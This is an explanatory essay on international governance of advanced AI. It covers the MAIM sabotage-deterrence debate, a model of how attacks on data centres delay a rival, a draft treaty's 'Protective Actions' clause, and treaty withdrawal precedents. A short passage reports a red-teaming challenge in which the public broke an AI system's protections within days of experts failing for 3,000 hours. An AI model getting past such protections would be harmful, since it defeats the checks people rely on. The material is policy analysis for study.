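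MAIM's defenders answer that a state would start small and escalate only if the rival carried on, so that each step made the next more believable. A threat of limited intrusion is easier to believe than a threat of a missile strike, but largely because an intrusion does little damage, and a determined developer may accept that damage.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state may prefer to defy the threat, because giving in means losing its AI programme for certain, while defiance means losing it only if the sabotage works. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is useful even then. That state has to spend money on protection that it would otherwise spend on research, and it reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate. A threat against the riskiest methods may also push it towards safer ones.

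The point about safer methods seems the strongest. If rivals threaten only fully automated research, a developer that avoids it keeps the rest of its programme, so it loses much less by giving in than by being sabotaged. But the rivals would need to tell from outside whether humans were still doing some of the research, and Arnold doubts they could.

Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is coercing the others. Their argument has limited support in law, since most lawyers would not accept a missile strike on a data centre as self-defence against a weapon that does not exist yet, and threatening an unlawful strike would also be unlawful.

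Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) expect norms to change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but states came to live with nuclear deterrence as a threat that nobody carried out. MAIM would probably involve some actual sabotage, if only to show that the threat was serious.

The risk of war also comes from countries other than the two leading ones. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it cannot compete in AI by other means. Hendrycks and Khoja say such a country might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also fear preventive war, but allow that "carefully crafted deterrence measures" might be a better choice than racing.

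The United States could also reject MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy of fortifying data centres, hiding progress and threatening massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed lines. Delaney's recommendations for supporters of MAIM include keeping cybersecurity below the highest level so that rivals can see what a project is doing. AI companies would probably find this hard to accept, because the same gaps would let criminals in.

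Delaney breaks the forecast into three claims and gives his own probability for each. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China expects this, he gives a 60% chance that it will attack American projects and delay them by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The probability of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%.

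These are personal judgements. If each were ten percentage points higher, the result would be 39%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15%. Delaney also separates the value of MAIM from its likelihood. A forced delay might appeal to someone who thinks humanity needs many more years to make AI safe, but not to someone who thinks it would probably lead to nuclear war.

### How long attacks would delay a rival

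If destroying computing hardware would stop a rival for decades, the threat of doing so might hold both rivals back indefinitely. A 2026 quantitative model tests this idea. The modeller received comments from people on both sides of the debate, including Delaney, Abecassis and Khoja.

The model measures a country's progress in "effective" compute, which counts both its hardware and the efficiency of its algorithms. It projects how fast this will grow in the United States and China, assuming that more hardware also speeds up the search for better algorithms. It then removes some of the hardware and calculates how much later each country would reach superintelligence. It assumes that the damaged country keeps building data centres as planned, whatever the cost.

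A single attack delays a country only briefly, even if it destroys 90% of the country's computing power. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and is about to add 200 over the next year. If it loses 90 units now, it ends the year with 210 instead of 300. Without the attack, it would have reached 210 about four months earlier, assuming steady percentage growth.

Wider and repeated attacks cause more delay. But an attack during the final year before superintelligence doesn't delay it by more than three years in any of the scenarios, and the modeller's rough overall range is one to five years. The government under attack can recover much of the loss by taking over the surviving hardware and giving it to the leading developer. In one of the larger scenarios, this nearly cancels the effect of the attack. In some of the milder ones, the leading developer could end up with more computing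 power than it would have had without the attack.

As with strikes on nuclear programmes, attacks also delay a rival most when they come early, before there is much evidence that its project is dangerous. The modeller thinks China would find it almost impossible to attack the United States effectively, because China has less military reach and would have far more computing to destroy. If that is right, the threat of physical attack would deter China much more than it would deter the United States.

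These results depend on assumptions that nobody has been able to test. If investors pulled out after the first attack and the government did not replace their money, the delay could be much longer. The model covers physical attacks on computing, so it provides little evidence about whether cyberattacks or sanctions would work. But it does weaken the case that destroying data centres could permanently prevent superintelligence.

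Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold only for some years, until states have built a verification system they can trust. A delay of three years might be long enough to negotiate one. But the two governments would be negotiating after one had bombed the other, and the damaged side would have a strong reason to move its research into hidden and fortified sites.

### The conditions in Article XII

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would let states use many of the same methods, but only under certain conditions. Its Article XII authorises "Protective Actions" to stop anyone from building superintelligence. These include computer sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware.

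| Subject | What the draft requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of the agreement's limits | How strong the evidence must be |
| Necessity | The action must be necessary and proportionate | The acting state judges this first |
| Last resort | Sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council should come first | Emergencies and "time-sensitive situations" are exempt |
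| Aims | No annexation, regime change or seizure of resources, and as little harm to civilians as practical | Protection of civilians is "subject to mission requirements" |
| Public statement | The acting state names its purpose, its targets and its terms for stopping | It may wait until security permits |
| Ending | The action ends when the coalition certifies that the work has stopped, when the chips are verifiably gone, or when the acting state says the threat is over | Either superpower can block the coalition's certificate |
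| Review | The Executive Council examines each action | The draft sets no deadline |

These conditions deal with some of the objections to MAIM. The draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP is a much clearer line than an intelligence recursion. The draft also presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond the limit without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so the acting state does not have to prove the developer's intent.

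However, the presumption covers a lot of harmless work. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit, and it has been public since January 2025 without threatening anyone's survival. The draft's Technical Body could approve a large medical model in advance. But if a company trained one without approval, that would apparently meet the evidence requirement, and only the rules on necessity and last resort would protect the company from attack.

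The public statement is an improvement on covert sabotage because a government whose data centre had failed would learn who did it, why, and what would make the sabotage stop. Under MAIM, it might have to guess, and it could guess the wrong country. But a publicly admitted attack is harder for the other side's leaders to ignore, so secrecy sometimes makes it easier to avoid a war, as it probably did after Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor in 2007.

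### Strike first, review later

Suppose a member of the agreement sees signs that 10,000 H100s are training a model in an undeclared building abroad. The training run could pass the limit in two days, so the member treats the case as an emergency, skips the sanctions, destroys the building and then publishes its statement. Months later, inspectors find that the chips had been running a model that answered questions for a bank's customers.

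This kind of mistake is hard to prevent under the draft because the acting state assesses its own evidence, and others examine it only after the damage. The draft does not specify what counts as "credible evidence", which could mean a warning with a 32% chance of being right or two independent sources. It also does not require a state to wait for a ruling, since Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

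If the Council finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or poorly targeted, it can impose the same penalties as for other breaches, but the draft does not list compensation for the victim among them.

The Council may not be able to make that finding, because the United States and China would both have to agree to it. The United States could apparently block any criticism of itself if it had bombed the bank's servers, and it could also protect Britain if Britain had done so with American approval. An earlier version of the draft would at least have required the Council to report on each action to all the members, but the newer version drops that duty.

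The weakness also affects the draft's promise of peace, under which members agree not to retaliate against a Protective Action that meets the conditions. If the Council cannot decide whether an action met them, the attacker and the target will disagree, and the target could claim that the promise does not apply.

Negotiators could fix some of these problems without slowing the response to a genuine emergency. They could define the evidence required and bar the acting state from the review, as the Chemical Weapons Convention bars both accuser and accused from the vote on a challenge inspection. They could also make states pay for mistaken strikes, which would give governments a reason to check their evidence before acting.

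### Force against states that never signed

Article XII covers both members and non-members, but their legal positions are quite different. A state may allow foreign forces to act on its territory, so members could perhaps consent in advance to Protective Actions against themselves. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent is still valid if the government objects at the time of the action.

Cyprus is the best-known example. In 1960 it signed a treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey each act alone to restore the order the treaty had set up if they could not agree on joint action. Turkey relied on this when it invaded in July 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military government. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention, but Turkish troops are still on the island. Lawyers still dispute whether the treaty allowed force at all. Article XII is clearer, since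 it explicitly mentions military action and forbids permanent occupation. But it also lets the acting state decide that a threat has not yet ended, and Turkey has been able to make a similar claim for more than 50 years.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not accepted them. The draft nevertheless treats a non-member's training run as a violation of limits it never accepted. Members can promise not to punish one another for attacking a non-member, but they cannot take away its right to defend itself or to ask its allies for help.

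The UN Charter is a further obstacle. Under Article 103, Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty, so two states cannot exempt themselves from the Charter's ban on force by treaty. Scher and colleagues rely instead on self-defence under Article 51. They argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that it could arrive so fast that states would have to act in advance.

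But this is the argument for preventive force, which most governments reject, and the draft cannot make such force lawful against a state that has not joined. At most, if nearly every country joined the treaty, that would be evidence that states now read Article 51 more broadly. Even then, lawyers would ask how a training run slightly above the limit could count as an imminent attack.

The Security Council could lawfully authorise force against an outsider. The United States and China would already agree, so they would need seven more votes and would have to persuade Britain, France and Russia not to veto the resolution. If Russia were the country training the model, it would veto the resolution. The draft mentions an appeal to the Council only as one of the milder steps that should normally come before a Protective Action, so a state could make the appeal, lose the vote and go ahead.

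### Why the authors write the threat down

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they could have left all this unstated, as is common in similar agreements. They include it because they think the threat is central to making the agreement work, and that it deters states more effectively if they know what to expect. They also argue that a written rule can limit misuse by specifying when an attack is acceptable and requiring the attacker to explain itself. They apply the rule to outsiders because they regard even one superintelligence, built by anyone, as comparable in danger to a full-scale nuclear war.

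The argument about misuse is reasonable, because a government that has to name its target and its terms for stopping will find it somewhat harder to turn a limited strike into a war of conquest, and others can quote the text against it. But states also use written permissions as excuses. A government that already wanted to bomb a rival's data centres could call the attack a Protective Action, and some countries that would otherwise object might stay silent.

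The paper's precedents are not entirely encouraging. It cites the Security Council's power to use force, but that power belongs to the Council and not to individual states. It also cites Stuxnet, the June 2025 strikes on Iran, and Operation Desert Fox, in which the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998 after Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors. Iraq had already ended its banned weapons programmes. The inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years.

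## Withdrawal, suspension and expiry

Most arms control agreements let members leave, so a government that wants to escape a treaty's limits often doesn't have to break the treaty. Leaving is still unilateral, because the other members have no say in it.

A state may be able to leave a treaty that has no exit clause, such as the UN Charter. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member may leave if all the others agree, or if the parties evidently meant to allow it. A state can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances. The International Court of Justice rejected this plea when Hungary made it in the Danube dam case, but Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks the plea might succeed for an AI agreement if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

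A state can gain more by threatening to leave a treaty than by leaving it. Suppose a treaty is worth 6 to state A and 10 to state B, and would collapse if A left, leaving A with 5 and B with 2. A would lose 1 and B would lose 8, so B has good reason to make concessions to keep A in. But if B gives way, A can make the same threat again next year.

A threat to withdraw from or suspend a treaty fails when the other side cares more about something else. According to *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* (Drozdenko, 2026), Russia tried to use the New START nuclear treaty as leverage to discourage American aid to Ukraine. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but the aid continued.

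### North Korea's last day of notice

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and describe the events. The departing state alone judges whether its reasons are sufficient. The Council can use the three months to negotiate or impose sanctions, but only if no permanent member objects.

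In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. When the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, citing American military exercises with South Korea and the agency's bias. The United States then agreed to direct talks. On 11 June North Korea announced that it was suspending the withdrawal, which would have taken effect the next day. The threat to leave helped it secure a deal in 1994, under which it froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

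The 1994 Agreed Framework collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and oil shipments to the country stopped. North Korea expelled international inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day.

North Korea argued that it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993 and so needed only one more. Its critics replied that Article X does not provide for pausing a notice, and that North Korea had cancelled its notice in 1993 and had to start again, which would have kept it in the treaty until April 2003. Others doubted that a state could lawfully leave to escape the consequences of an earlier breach. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal and that the United States still considers North Korea in violation. The treaty's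 members never ruled on whether the withdrawal was valid, and officials at their meetings kept North Korea's nameplate out of sight to avoid the question.

Three more months of membership would probably have changed little, because the inspectors had already left and North Korea had about 8,000 spent fuel rods it could extract plutonium from. The IAEA reported the case to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

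### What other exits removed

| Exit | Notice | What the others lost |
|---|---|---|
| The US leaves the INF Treaty, August 2019 | Six months | The ban on a class of missiles; inspections had ended in 2001 |
| Russia suspends New START, February 2023 | None | Data on Russian forces, most notifications and any prospect of new inspections |
| New START expires, February 2026 | A date known in advance | All limits on numbers, and the promise not to interfere with satellites |
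| Five European states leave the landmine convention, December 2025 to February 2026 | Six months | Their promise not to use mines, and their annual reports on stocks |

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The United States said Russia had deployed a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal and immediately suspended its own obligations, so it no longer observed the treaty's limits during the notice period. The United States tested a missile that the treaty had banned 16 days after the treaty ended. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles first, but dropped this promise in August 2025.

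New START required three months' notice for withdrawal but had no clause on suspension. By suspending the treaty in 2023, Russia could stop sending data at once while saying it still respected the numerical limits, as TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* recounts. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in response. Both sides also stopped exchanging recordings of flight-test signals. The treaty required these exchanges for up to five missile tests a year, according to Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

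These losses soon made it harder to judge compliance. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, an American report for 2024 said Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have slightly exceeded it for a time. On-site inspections might have allowed the United States to determine whether it had.

Inspections and data exchanges under the US-Russia treaty had already stopped in practice when it expired in 2026. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* describes them as ending with the treaty, which is true only in the legal sense. Expiry removed what remained, including the cap on warheads and, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, limits of 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 800 launchers in total.

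The countries that left the landmine convention were Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia or its territory of Kaliningrad. They cited the threat from Russia, which never joined. They left openly and by the rules, but Ukraine could not, because the convention does not let a withdrawal take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention instead, and some members objected that the text does not allow this. A strict exit clause may therefore lead a state at war to suspend a treaty without notice.

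### After New START

In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after it expired, without verification, if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally accepted. He wanted a new treaty that included China, and China refused to take part, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia and the United States did agree to restore the high-level military dialogue they had suspended in 2021.

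Russia has since said that it has no obligations under the treaty but will stay within the old limits as long as the United States does too, according to a Reuters report relayed by Fakti.bg. American officials met Russian and then Chinese officials in Geneva in February 2026 to discuss a broader agreement. By August that effort seemed to have stalled. A source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that the two sides were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

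In November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, without a timetable or a plan for arms control talks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. The United States and Russia still watch each other's forces with satellites, which can count missile silos and bombers but not the warheads inside a missile. Both countries have spare warheads in storage that they could load.

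### When a notice period gives real warning

Notice of withdrawal protects the other members if it lasts longer than they need to respond, for example by building the forbidden weapon themselves. It can also protect them if inspections or other safeguards continue after the departing state has left. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is weak here because the IAEA's comprehensive inspections normally depend on membership in the treaty. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to demand the right to take it back if the buyer abandons its safeguards.

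Long notice periods suited battleships, which took years to build. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships. It began building the *Yamato*, far larger than the treaty allowed, in November 1937, and the ship entered service in December 1941. Other navies therefore had seven years after the notice to build ships of their own.

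AI chips that are already installed leave much less time. Suppose an agreement requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, and a member has 100,000 H100s running AI models for users at an inspected site. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP on those chips would take about 23 days.

If the withdrawing party obeys the rules until the notice runs out, it can start on day 365 and finish on day 388. If a rival with the same number of chips takes 30 days to decide to leave too, it will finish on day 418. The rival falls behind only by the time it spent deciding, so the notice has worked fairly well.

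But the member could instead expel the inspectors and start training on the day it gives notice. It would finish on day 23, with 342 days of notice still to run. It would have broken the agreement, but the other members would have had three weeks to respond, and a three-year notice period would not have given them any longer.

Removing chips during the notice period helps if it happens early. The table shows how long the same training run would take if the member expelled the inspectors after giving up some of its chips.

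| Chips still in the country | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 23 days |
| 50,000 | 46 days |
| 10,000 | 231 days |
| 1,000 | Over six years |

Removing the first half of the chips therefore gives the others only three more weeks. A government that meant to cheat would do so before many of the chips had been removed.

### Leaving the draft treaty on superintelligence

The draft by Scher and colleagues lasts indefinitely and lets a member leave with 12 months' notice. Its wording on extraordinary events is almost the same as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's, but it does not require the departing state to say what the events are. During those 12 months, the state must remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. After withdrawing, it can still face Protective Actions, including military strikes.

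Scher and colleagues say these terms go further than any earlier withdrawal clause they found. They also admit that barriers to leaving are hard to enforce, and cite North Korea, which kept building nuclear weapons under sanctions. A small country might comply with the removal clause under pressure from the United States and China, but it is hard to imagine either of those two complying. A government that believes its supreme interests are in danger would have to ship its best computers to a foreign site approved by its main rival. If it refused, the others could only apply pressure or attack a nuclear power.

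The researchers mention stronger methods that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. They could also put the most important data centres in third countries, whose governments could seize them. Any of these safeguards would still work after a country withdrew. But a country that can shut down its rival's chips can also threaten to do so over an unrelated dispute, and hackers would try hard to get control of the switches.

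Finke recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than the period in most of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites. He starts from a different danger, that a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a large training run and begins building a data centre. The fastest such build so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice at once could resume training before the outsider caught up. Four months is a reasonable limit on how long a departing state should have to wait, but this reasoning leaves open how the remaining members would protect themselves from that state, which may already have its data centres.

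### Deciding when the limits can end

Members may also want to end an agreement together because the danger has passed. Finke looked at arms control and environmental treaties signed between 1922 and 2017 and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty could end. He also compared seven ways to decide when an AI agreement should raise its cap on training compute.

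| Basis for raising the cap | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Respect for sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the text | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
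| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Members set the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Accuracy means how well the condition tracks the real risk, and Finke weights it most heavily, followed by sovereignty. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and some are open to question. He rates an absence of incidents as medium for accuracy and high for verification, but he also warns that people could stage incidents to keep the cap in place, and that safety under the cap is weak evidence of safety without it. Governments may also miss real incidents, as Australia missed the intrusion into its Medicare portal.

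Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, gets the best rating for accuracy, but it is hard to write a test for. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. After the challenge opened to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that raised its cap after the 3,000 hours would have done so too soon.

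He therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them in that time, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

The weakness is that the limits would apparently lapse if the members could not agree on an extension either. A member that wanted to resume training would only have to refuse every proposal until the five years were up. Companies that expected this could spend the fifth year preparing their data centres. New START ended in a similar way, after one side offered to keep the limits and the other did not take up the offer.

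Scher and colleagues chose the opposite default, under which the limits stay until the United States and China both agree to relax them. They suggest waiting for conditions such as a multi-year record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Some critics who would prefer to continue AI development slowly, under international control, object that this is not an exit plan and that the draft's ban on research would delay the safety work needed to end the halt. The draft's defenders answer that the governing body can allow more training once researchers make a convincing case, and that people who know more than we do now should settle the details.

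The critics are partly right. The draft has a procedure for changing the limits, with a review conference every three years, but its suggested conditions for a change are in the commentary and are not binding. If China thought researchers had met those conditions and the United States disagreed, the limits would stay. China could then leave only by giving up its chips, and it might prefer to break the agreement and keep them.
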